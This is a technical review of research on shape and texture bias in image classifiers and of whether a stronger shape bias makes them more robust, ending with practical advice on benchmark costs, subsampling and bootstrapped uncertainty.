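A network may classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant even though its inner layers still encode the cat's shape. Hermann and colleagues tested for this by freezing ImageNet-trained networks and training linear classifiers on the activations of one layer. One classifier predicted the shape of a cue-conflict image and another predicted its texture. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

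A linear classifier applied to AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape for 77.9% of images and the texture for 65.6%. For ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. The networks' own answers matched the shape in only 19.3% of cases for AlexNet and 16.3% for ResNet-50, so most of the shape information in these layers was not reflected in the answers. Shape also became harder to extract in AlexNet's fully connected layers and after ResNet-50's final averaging over positions.

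The comparison slightly favours the linear classifiers, because they trained on cue-conflict images labelled by shape, whereas the networks trained only on photographs. Even so, the result shows that part of the texture preference arises near the output. If a preference arises there, retraining a small part of the network could change its cue-conflict score without changing what its earlier layers can detect.

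### Is convolution the cause?

Kayyam (2026) makes the strongest case that architecture causes texture bias. *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a presentation of a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that feed-forward CNNs are fundamentally texture-biased and that more data or augmentation won't fix this. Each filter covers a small region, which favours local patterns, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. On this view, augmentation can change a network's answers without changing the mechanism, and the bias returns when the images change.

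The case study behind the argument is very small, which makes it easy to follow:

1. Each picture is 28 × 28 pixels and contains one square or one circle, at a random size and position.
2. In training, every square is filled with a grating and every circle with dots. Either cue alone is enough to get every training picture right.
3. A CNN, a ViT, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a "sparse" CNN, which silences weak activations, each train on 5,000 pictures for 10 epochs. Kayyam uses no augmentation and averages over 10 runs.
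4. The 2,000 test pictures come in four versions: the training pairing, the reversed pairing, texture alone (filling the whole picture) and shape alone.

All the models were nearly perfect on the training pairing of shape and texture. When the pairing was reversed, accuracy collapsed because predictions followed the texture. They all also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam points out that the cue-conflict and suppression tests therefore agree here, unlike in the dispute between Geirhos and Burgert.

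The results for the other models are a problem for the claim about convolution. An MLP connects every unit to every pixel, so it has no small filters or pooling. Kayyam describes it as having no spatial bias, which means any reliance on texture "must emerge from data alone". If an MLP also favours the grating over the square, convolution isn't needed to produce a texture preference. To blame convolution, we would need to see the CNN rely on texture much more than the MLP does on the same pictures, but Kayyam reports that texture dominates across models. Kayyam explains the ViT's result by saying that cutting the image into patches keeps some local bias, which may be right but doesn't apply to the MLP.

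A simpler explanation is that texture is easier to learn from these pictures. A circle fills about 79% of the square that encloses it, so the two shapes differ only in the corners, while the grating and the dots differ everywhere inside the object. With 5,000 pictures in batches of 256, training also lasts only about 200 updates. A model that learns the easier cue first could reach near-perfect accuracy from texture before training pushed it to use the corners. The tests add to the imbalance, because the texture-only test shows more texture than the training pictures did, while the shape-only test replaces the familiar filling.

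Hermann and colleagues balanced the two cues more fairly by using figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Shape and texture are both letters in these figures and differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter. This shows that CNNs can learn global shape when the labels require it, but not which cue they would rely on when both predict the label, which is Kayyam's question.

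A direct test of convolution's role replaced every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with attention. The shape bias was 20.2%, against 23.2% for the ordinary version. This form of attention covers only a window of 7 × 7 positions, so the change removes convolution but keeps local processing. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The network with the highest shape bias has recurrent connections, one of the directions Kayyam recommends, but a single network is weak evidence.

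Architecture has some effect on whether a model favours texture or shape. AlexNet gave more shape answers than ResNet-50 when both were trained with the same objectives, and among 16 accurate ImageNet networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. The BagNet architecture prevents a model from using global shape, but an ordinary ResNet-50 has no such limit.

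Kayyam's narrower claim is better supported. The abstract of *Position* states that evidence for shape bias typically reflects reliance on local fragments instead of the relations between parts. The poor results of stylised training on scrambled layouts and visual anagrams fit this well, but they don't show that every kind of training must fall short.

### Silencing weak activations and widening the pooling

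Two other groups changed the network but not the training pictures. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, were inspired by the brain, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one picture. In each channel of a layer, they keep the $K$ strongest responses (in absolute value) across all positions and set the others to zero. With $K=2$, the responses 0.1, −0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 become 0, −0.9, 0, 0 and 0.8.

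Applying this to a trained AlexNet or VGG-16 raised its shape bias to about the level of the best ViTs in the comparison when the layer kept 10% or 20% of its responses. The scores varied widely between the 16 categories. The change could also damage the network's texture recognition, which the ratio alone wouldn't measure.

Training with the operation in place gives better evidence. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, keeping 20% of the responses in one layer, and tested on photographs and stylised versions of them. For the last row below, they replaced the surviving responses in each channel with their average.

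| ResNet-18 | Photographs, set 1 | Stylised, set 1 | Photographs, set 2 | Stylised, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Strongest 20% of responses | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Strongest 20%, averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Accuracy on stylised images rose by 6 to 7 points with no loss on photographs. The averaged version keeps only the positions of the strong responses and one number per channel, but it matched or beat the ordinary network on stylised images. So the positions seem to contain much of the useful shape information.

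This intervention improved scores on a second test, but that test also relies on style transfer. The researchers chose classes with distinctive shapes, which probably helps. A similar operation barely changed the scores on visual anagrams. Kayyam's sparse CNN did better than the ordinary one on squares and circles, both with reversed pairings and with shape alone, but not on textured versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing).

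Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, made an even smaller change by dilating the max-pooling in a pretrained ResNeXt-50. With a dilation of 2, max-pooling skips every other position, so a window of 3 × 3 values spans 5 × 5 positions. They froze all the convolutional weights and trained only the final layer on each of six small datasets.

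They also compared a ResNeXt-50 that had more widely spaced convolutional filters and was trained on ImageNet. The first column of numbers is their measure of how much a dataset depends on shape. It compares each image with a copy smoothed to remove fine detail but keep strong edges, and a value near 1 means the two are almost the same.

| Dataset | Shape measure | Ordinary | Wider pooling | Wider filters |
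|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on textures and dogs as a sign of a shift towards shape. But wider pooling also lowered accuracy on sketches, where such a shift should help most. The network's later filters had been trained on the output of ordinary pooling, so general damage to the network would explain the results about as well. Sawada and colleagues suggest using wider pooling only when the shape measure exceeds 0.8, yet accuracy fell on two of the four datasets above that threshold. They report no cue-conflict score, so they haven't established that wider pooling increased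 shape bias. The results for wider filters are more convincing. Accuracy rose on all four datasets that depend on shape, although it fell severely on dog breeds.

### Starting with poor vision

The developmental visual diet (DVD) of Lu and colleagues changes training pictures over time, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. A training schedule converts each epoch into an age and alters the pictures in three ways:

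- **Sharpness.** The pictures start out blurred. For a picture $w$ pixels wide and an acuity $x$ (1 for normal adult vision), the width of the Gaussian blur is $\sigma = \frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$. At an acuity of 20/600, where a person must stand 20 feet away to see what others see at 600, a 224-pixel picture gets a blur of about 9 pixels. At normal acuity the blur is 0.3 pixels.
- **Contrast.** The method splits each picture into patterns of different fineness (its spatial frequencies) and deletes the weak ones. At age $t$ in months, it deletes everything with less power than

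$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

  where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\beta=0.0001$ and $C_t=0$ at birth, only patterns with at least one ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power survive. The threshold falls to zero as $C_t$ reaches 1.
- **Colour.** Each picture is a mixture of its grey and colour versions, from fully grey for a newborn to full colour for an adult.

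Lu and colleagues chose three versions that differ in speed and other settings. A slow schedule keeps the network on poor pictures for longer. The last column of the table gives the share of images in IllusionBench for which the network named the hidden shape. Each of the set's 6,874 images shows a scene, such as a landscape, arranged to form the shape of some other object.

| ResNet-50 | Months of age per epoch | Shape bias, 280,000 training images | Shape bias, 1.5 million | Hidden shapes named |
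|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 32% | 34% | 8.7% |
| DVD-P (favours accuracy) | 4 | 73% | 70% | 16.4% |
| DVD-B (balanced) | 2 | 82% | 83% | – |
| DVD-S (favours shape) | 1 | 94% | 90% | 36.2% |

The strongest version more than quadrupled the hidden-shape score, so the change isn't limited to cue-conflict images. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images named only 14.3% of the hidden shapes despite its high shape bias, and GPT-4o named 15.2%. DVD-S is an ordinary feed-forward CNN, which counts against Kayyam's prediction that such networks need a new architecture. However, hidden shapes of this kind may be easier to make out when a picture is blurred, so a network trained on blurred pictures may have an advantage on this test that it wouldn't have on, say, visual anagrams.

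DVD-P more than doubled the shape bias but added only about 8 points on hidden shapes, leaving it close to a large ViT (17.1%). A network can therefore improve a lot on cue-conflict images without improving much on hidden shapes.

The preference for shape appeared early, at a simulated age of about 20 months, and then stayed fairly stable. To test whether the order mattered, Lu and colleagues presented the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order. The shape bias was lower than with the natural order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. The order therefore contributes to the shape bias, and so do the altered pictures themselves.

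Contrast mattered most. When only contrast matured, the shape bias was 73%, compared with 34% for ordinary training and 85% when contrast, sharpness and colour all matured. Maturing sharpness alone gave 41%, and sharpness with colour gave 44%. Hermann and colleagues also found a small effect from blur, a gain of about 6 points. Deleting weak patterns removes most fine texture and leaves the strong, large-scale structure, so this method works partly like stylisation, by making texture a less useful cue for a while.

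*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2026) trains self-supervised networks on videos of objects using a related diet. Training moves from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and keeps the frames in their natural order, but has no separate contrast stage. The tests include cue-conflict images and silhouettes. A comparison with DVD under the same training would show whether natural motion can replace the contrast stage.

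### Asking the model for shape or texture

Users can change the shape bias of vision-language models without any training. Gavrikov and colleagues found the first sign that language matters when they compared the shape bias of eleven models with that of their image encoders. Eight of the models use the same CLIP encoder, and their differences from it range from −3.9 to +4.2 points, so the language part of the model must account for the variation. However, only four of the eleven differences were statistically significant. The two largest came with losses of 11 and 14 points in cue accuracy, which suggests that part of the shift reflects poorer recognition.

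Gavrikov and colleagues then asked models to identify either the shape or the texture in each cue-conflict image. Compared with a neutral question, asking for shape changed the answers little, while asking for texture changed them more. Synonyms of the two words also worked to some extent, so the effect doesn't depend on one exact phrase.

To look for stronger prompts, Gavrikov and colleagues had a language model repeatedly write new ones, telling it the shape bias and cue accuracy that each prompt produced. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best prompts for shape and for texture differed by 23.3 points in shape bias. Across the experiments, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while cue accuracy stayed between about 80% and 91%. The search used the test images, so these prompts may work less well on new pictures, and the researchers offer them only as proof that such prompts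 exist.

Even the strongest prompts didn't make a model report the texture consistently. People told to ignore shape in the 2018 experiment didn't consistently report the texture either.

Gavrikov and colleagues also used prompts to steer models on images that combine the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. They searched for new prompts for these images, which shifted the preference for coarse structure only weakly, by less than 6 percentage points in each of two models (between 32.9% and 38.6% in InternVL-Chat 1.1, and between 48.7% and 54.5% in LLaVA-NeXT 7B). The experiment doesn't test whether a prompt that favours shape also helps a model to recognise sketches, silhouettes or scrambled layouts.

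## Whether a stronger shape bias makes a classifier more robust

Much of the work on raising shape bias aims to make classifiers more robust. The title of the 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues ends with the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". They reason that noise, rain and snow easily destroy local texture but leave an object's outline recognisable, so a network that relies on shape should lose less accuracy. They suggest that people cope well with distorted images for the same reason.

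### The original evidence

Geirhos and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, testing both on increasingly distorted photographs. Neither network had trained on the distortions, which included noise, lower contrast and filters that kept only fine or only coarse detail. The stylised network was more accurate on almost all of them and came close to human accuracy. It did worse only on low-pass filtered (blurred) images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

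They also report results on ImageNet-C. The table gives clean accuracy, the mean corruption error (mCE) and the errors for four of the 15 corruption types. Lower is better in every column except clean accuracy.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 56.6 | 76.8 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | 89.3 |
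| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 69.7 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 55.7 | 73.2 |

Adding stylised images to the training photographs lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruption types, all except zoom blur and brightness. People usually cite this result as evidence that a stronger shape bias makes a classifier more robust. But the network trained only on stylised images has by far the highest shape bias, 81%, and a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary network. The network with the best mCE has a shape bias of only 33% to 37%, depending on the study.

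Besides making texture useless for recognising the class, stylisation exposes the network to a wide variety of colours, contrasts and local patterns. Varied training images often improve robustness whichever cue the network uses, so the gain in mCE could come from the variety alone. To separate the two effects, researchers need to raise shape bias without adding styles, and to add styles while keeping texture useful.

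### Separating shape from style

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, did both. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 25,784 training images, and varied the pictures:

- **Photographs:** the ordinary images.
- **Stylised photographs:** the same images in the style of random paintings.
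- **Edge maps:** outlines from an edge-detection network, with every pixel either black or white.
- **Stylised edge maps:** edge maps in the style of random paintings.
- **Edge maps, then stylised photographs:** one set after the other.
- **Blend:** the pixel-by-pixel average of a stylised edge map and the original photograph.

The photograph network trained for 100 epochs. The others trained for 75 epochs on altered pictures, then 75 more on a mixture that included photographs. All six ended with about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so clean accuracy can't explain their differences on corrupted images.

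For 100 of the cue-conflict images, both the shape class and the texture class were among the 20 classes. The table gives the answer counts on these images and the shape bias calculated from them with the usual formula. The last column is the plain average accuracy over ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types and five severities, so higher is better.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
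|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The edge-map network gave four times as many shape answers as the photograph network but was 2.7 percentage points less accurate on corrupted images. It had learned to use outlines, since it recognised 77.9% of edge maps made from the validation photographs, against 18.5% for the photograph network. The blend network gave the fewest shape answers of the five altered versions and was the most robust. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

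The main measure of shape bias is the number of shape answers, and this choice affects how strong the result looks. By that count, training on edge maps gives a stronger shape bias than training on stylised photographs (46 answers against 34). The usual measure is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, and it reverses the order, with 75% for edge maps and 94% for stylised photographs, because the stylised network almost never answers with the texture. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images is −0.14 by the count and 0.26 by the ratio. With so few networks, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The edge-map network is still enough to show that shape bias can rise substantially by either measure without improving robustness.

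The pattern held with other networks and more classes. On 200 classes, training on edge maps before stylised photographs gave more shape answers than training on stylised photographs alone (337 against 273, out of 880) but lower accuracy on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%). With ResNet-50 and the original 20 classes, the edge-map network scored 52.2% on corrupted images, below the photograph network's 58.0%.

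Edge maps look very different from photographs, and in the second stage of training, the loss weighted them only a hundredth as much as photographs. The network may therefore use outlines in edge maps but still rely largely on texture in noisy photographs. If so, the experiment shows that one way of raising the cue-conflict score doesn't improve robustness, but not whether relying on shape in photographs would.

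While the edge-map network trained on photographs, Mummadi and colleagues also replaced the mean and standard deviation of its internal feature maps with random values, which they call style randomisation. This raised the number of shape answers but did not make the network robust. They suggest that the training images themselves need to vary widely while staying close to natural photographs, which fits the success of the blend.

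They also tested whether an ordinary network already has robust features. They froze the convolutional weights of a photograph-trained network and retrained only the scaling and shifting parameters of its normalisation layers, on one corruption at a time. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, and on frost from 66.6% to 81.0%. Retraining the same parameters on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Training on the test corruptions breaks ImageNet-C's rules, but the results suggest that the network had already learned useful features and gave them little weight, much as Hermann and colleagues found for shape.

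### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Mummadi and colleagues compared a handful of networks they had trained themselves. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for the same relationship in 48 existing networks. All are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so neither architecture nor extra data can explain a correlation. The networks differ in how they were trained. Fifteen used adversarial training with various limits on the attack, 12 used augmentation, 10 used modern training recipes, 6 used contrastive learning and 3 trained on stylised images. Of the remaining two, one was the ordinary baseline and the other kept its convolutional filters fixed at random values.

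Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test themselves on one system, because published scores often come from inconsistent image processing. They grouped the tests into four kinds and averaged the accuracies within each:

- ordinary photographs (ImageNet and two variants of its validation set)
- robustness (19 corruptions from ImageNet-C, ten newer corruptions, and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A)
- changes of concept (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylised images)
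- adversarial attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale

They then computed rank correlations with shape bias and counted only those with a p-value below 0.05. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. This finding depends on the measure, since the more accurate networks lean towards shape on the REFINED-BIAS images. When the adversarially trained networks were left out, shape bias correlated only with the concept tests, and only moderately. It had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions.

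Shape bias and robustness are loosely related across individual networks. In the rows for adversarially trained networks, the limit is the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel during training, again out of 255.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-R | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 39.9% |
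| Ordinary | 21% | 76.1% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 1 | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 12.3% |

The modern training recipe lowers shape bias slightly but improves the score on corrupted images by nine points. DeepAugment with AugMix raises both shape bias and that score. Of the six networks, the one trained only on stylised images has the highest shape bias and is the easiest to attack.

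The shape-biased network's low accuracy on corrupted images is partly due to its low accuracy on clean ones. It keeps 66% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 54% for the ordinary network, so by that measure Geirhos and colleagues were right that it degrades less. But the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix keeps 79% with a much lower shape bias.

In adversarially trained networks, raising the attack limit from 0.5 to 8 increases shape bias from 37% to 72% but steadily lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C from 40.1% to 28.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R and under attack peaks at a limit of 1, where shape bias is 45%. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture works best here. However, the 15 networks had identical training settings apart from the attack limit, so the limit alone could explain the changes in shape bias and in every other score.

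The pattern is different again on ImageNet-A, where only networks with a strong texture bias did noticeably better. But the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, was 10.4 points less accurate than the best network, which had a shape bias of 17%.

In the same study, networks with a stronger shape bias usually keep more of their accuracy after low-pass filtering, which blurs the image (rank correlation 0.66). The network trained only on stylised images is an exception, which helps explain why stylised training failed on blurred images. It keeps 56% of its accuracy, averaged over four filter strengths, while the ordinary network keeps 63%.

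### Renditions and the texture-bias hypothesis

Corruptions damage shape as well as texture, so they may not be the best test of whether a shape bias helps. Renditions change texture far more than outline. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the texture bias hypothesis, which holds that CNNs favour texture and that this harms their robustness. If the hypothesis is right, training a network to rely less on texture should lower its error on ImageNet-R.

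Hendrycks and colleagues take their results on ImageNet-R as support for the hypothesis that a stronger shape bias makes a classifier more robust. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an error of 63.9% on this dataset. Training with stylised images lowers the error to 58.5%, AugMix to 58.9% and DeepAugment to 57.8%, while speckle noise, a simpler augmentation, lowers it only to 62.1%.

Shape bias figures from Gavrikov and Keuper fit this reading for some of the networks. Shape bias is 21% for the ordinary network, 30% for AugMix, 39% for DeepAugment and 52% for the two combined. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises in the same order, from 36.2% to 41.0%, 42.3% and 46.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet-C does too, so these methods may simply make networks better at handling unfamiliar pictures.

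Other results fit less well with the idea that a stronger shape bias makes a classifier more robust. Training only on stylised images raises shape bias to 81%, yet accuracy on ImageNet-R is lower than with AugMix. A ResNet-152 with ordinary training has an error of 58.7%, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained with stylised images, so greater depth helps about as much as changing the texture of the training images. Results for adversarial training vary between networks. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network with an attack limit of 4, which classified 31.4% of ImageNet-R correctly, less than the ordinary ResNet-50. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a network with the same limit that scored 38.9%, more than the ordinary ResNet-50.

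The benefit also doesn't extend to every kind of change. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of shop fronts in North America and tested them on shop fronts in France. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentations they tried helped much. One explanation they suggest is that augmentation mainly counteracts texture bias, which would help little when the shops differ in architecture and design.

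### Comparisons across architectures

Shape bias and robustness correlate positively across classifiers with different architectures. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 43 classifiers: 13 CNNs, 11 ViTs, seven CNN-ViT hybrids and 12 vision-language models. They measured accuracy under contrast changes, high-pass and low-pass filtering, Gaussian noise and phase noise, which scrambles the positions of an image's patterns. The rank correlation between average accuracy on these images and cue-conflict shape bias was 0.79.

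This doesn't contradict the ResNet-50 study. Large recent networks tend to have both a higher shape bias and better robustness, and either could come from their size, training data or training recipe. Even in this group, a network with a higher shape bias can be clearly less robust. CLIP ViT-B/32 has a shape bias of 56% and an average relative accuracy of 70% on the corrupted images, while ConvNeXt-L, a large CNN, has a shape bias of 35% and an average of 78%.

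Heinert and colleagues found a better predictor in a suppression test. They made one version of each image with the texture smoothed away but the edges kept, and another with the shape broken up into 32 irregular cells, each filled with a random piece of the picture. If $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are a classifier's accuracies on the shape and texture versions and $Q_O$ its accuracy on the originals, their score is

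$$R_{\text{cd}}=\frac{Q_S+Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

ResNet-101 has accuracies of 32.6%, 84.8% and 98.9%, so its score is (0.326 + 0.848) / (2 × 0.989) = 0.59. Across the 43 classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on corrupted images. Unlike shape bias, it is higher when a network can use either shape or texture when the other is missing, which is closer to what a network must do on corrupted images. But part of the correlation is built in, since low-pass filtering also removes texture. The correlation might be lower for corruptions such as snow or JPEG compression.

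The combined score predicted robustness much less well for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, than for classification. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, its rank correlation with robustness was 0.47, compared with 0.76 for accuracy on the texture-smoothed images alone. On ADE20k, a more varied set of scenes, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.85. Shape information therefore seems to matter more for segmenting corrupted images than for classifying them.

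Researchers still try to make classifiers more robust by increasing their shape bias. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) proposes two kinds of regularisation, one based on spatial frequencies and one contrastive, to make CNNs favour shape and so resist corruptions. An improvement from such a method would support the claim that shape bias causes robustness only if equally strong regularisation that did not increase shape bias improved robustness less.

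Neither of the two correlation studies includes flip rates, but combining their figures with earlier ones gives a rough idea of the relationship. The ordinary ResNet-50, AugMix and NoisyMix have shape biases of 21%, 30% and 32%, and Erichson and colleagues report mean flip rates of 58.0, 37.6 and 28.5, so predictions became more stable as shape bias rose. But the consistency term in the training loss of AugMix and NoisyMix explains this stability more directly than shape bias does. Gavrikov and Keuper have published all 48 of their networks, so running them on ImageNet-P would test the relationship properly.

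### Which scores move together

Among the 48 ResNet-50s, networks that were more accurate on one test tended to be more accurate on most others. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other tests averaged 0.79, excluding stylised images and adversarial attacks, where accuracy followed different patterns. A second test adds most to a corruption benchmark when it can rank networks differently for a reason that matters in practice. The table compares each candidate for the second test with accuracy on corrupted images.

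| Test | Does it move with corruption accuracy? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-P flip rate | Often, but VGG-19 and ResNet-18 swap places, and adversarial training can improve stability while lowering corruption accuracy | Stability under shifts, rotation, tilt and scaling, which ImageNet-C lacks |
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | Yes, among ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet. Web-trained models can rank in the opposite order, as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 do | Recognition across styles, provided the training data is known |
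| Stylised images | No, among the 48 ResNet-50s | Recognition when texture is replaced but layout stays |
| Cue-conflict shape bias | Yes across mixed architectures (0.79). No among ResNet-50s without adversarial training | Which cue wins a conflict, but not a substitute for measuring robustness |
| Suppression of shape and texture | Strongly across 43 classifiers (0.95), with corruptions that partly resemble the suppression. Much less in segmentation | Which information the network can do without |
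| Adversarial attack | No, among the 48 ResNet-50s | Behaviour in the worst case |

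## Planning, running and reporting a set of tests

Two classifiers can rank in opposite orders on different tests, so most testers need to run several. The largest test requires about 12,000 times as many images as the smallest.

### What each test costs

The table shows how many images one classifier must process. The two right-hand columns are based on speeds of 1,000 images per second, which is plausible for an ordinary network on one graphics processor, and one image per second, which is closer to the speed of a model that answers in words.

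| Test | Images | At 1,000 per second | At 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| ImageNet-C | 3.75 million | 1 hour | 43 days |
| ImageNet-P | about 15.5 million | 4.3 hours | 179 days |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 8 hours |
| Cue-conflict images | 1,280 | 1 second | 21 minutes |
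| Suppression test, 800 photographs in 5 versions | 4,000 | 4 seconds | 67 minutes |

All of the tests are practical to run on an ordinary network, but ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P need to be cut down if the model is slow or the study compares dozens of training runs.

### Testing on part of a set

A smaller test on ImageNet-C should use fewer photographs but keep all the corruptions. Five photographs per class, or 5,000 in total, make 375,000 images across all 75 versions. This is a tenth of the full set, and the mCE keeps its usual meaning. The example code for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also uses 5,000 images per corruption and severity, on a related test set. AlexNet's published errors come from all 50,000 photographs, so it is best to run AlexNet on the same subset. An unusually hard selection then raises both the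 classifier's errors and the AlexNet errors they are divided by.

Testing on one photograph per class from ImageNet-P, with all ten sequences for each photograph, requires about 310,000 frames. The sequences must be kept whole, because skipping every second frame would create the harder version of the test.

The cue-conflict set is too small to subsample. If a test uses only a subset of its images, every classifier should get the same files, and the report should list them.

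### Sampling error

A score from a finite set of images would come out slightly differently on another set. If a classifier is wrong on a share $p$ of $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For an error of 60% on 5,000 images, the standard error is 0.7 points and the interval is 1.4 points either way.

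The formula doesn't apply directly to an average over ImageNet-C, because the 75 versions of a photograph aren't independent. A photograph that is hard to recognise in fog is probably hard in frost too. Bootstrapping handles this by resampling whole photographs. Each of 1,000 rounds draws 5,000 photographs at random from the 5,000, with replacement, and recomputes the mCE with all 75 versions of each. The interval to report is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same method works for flip rates if each photograph is drawn with all its sequences.

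The uncertainty in a shape bias score is harder to estimate because many test images share a source photograph. Suppose a classifier chooses the shape or the texture class on 768 cue-conflict images, and chooses shape on 169 of them. Its shape bias is 22%, and if the images were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the 95% interval about 3 points either way. But the full set of 1,280 images comes from only 160 object photographs and 48 texture photographs, so each texture appears about 27 times. If one patch of elephant skin is unusually easy to recognise, the classifier is more likely to choose texture on every image that uses it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also points out that some source pictures appear more often than others.

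To allow for this, resample the source pictures instead of the finished images:

1. Draw 160 object photographs from the 160 and 48 texture photographs from the 48, both with replacement.
2. Count each cue-conflict image as many times as its object was drawn multiplied by the times its texture was drawn. If the cat was drawn twice and the elephant skin three times, their combination counts six times. If the skin wasn't drawn, it counts zero times.
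3. Compute the shape bias from the weighted counts.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95%.

The interval can widen considerably. If answers to images with the same texture had a correlation of 0.1, the 768 images would carry about as much information as 307 independent ones, and the interval would grow from 3 points either way to 4.6. (The 0.1 is only an illustration.)

A comparison of two classifiers should use the same draws for both and compute the interval of the difference. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is less sensitive, because it ignores that both classifiers were tested on the same easy and hard images.

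None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. According to the ImageNet-C README, as reproduced by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, the baseline ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but one of the listed methods, Patch Uniform, started from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6. Patch Uniform's score of 74.3 is therefore an improvement of 6.3 points on its own baseline but only 2.4 on the listed one. A claimed improvement should be measured against a baseline trained with the same code.

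### Image sizes, files and prompts

ImageNet photographs are usually resized to 256 pixels and cropped to the central 224. ImageNet-C images are already 224 pixels wide, so this step is unnecessary, but RobustBench applied it to them until May 2022. Removing it swapped the top two entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. The step discards about 23% of the picture's area, and the enlargement probably also smooths some of the noise the test is meant to include.

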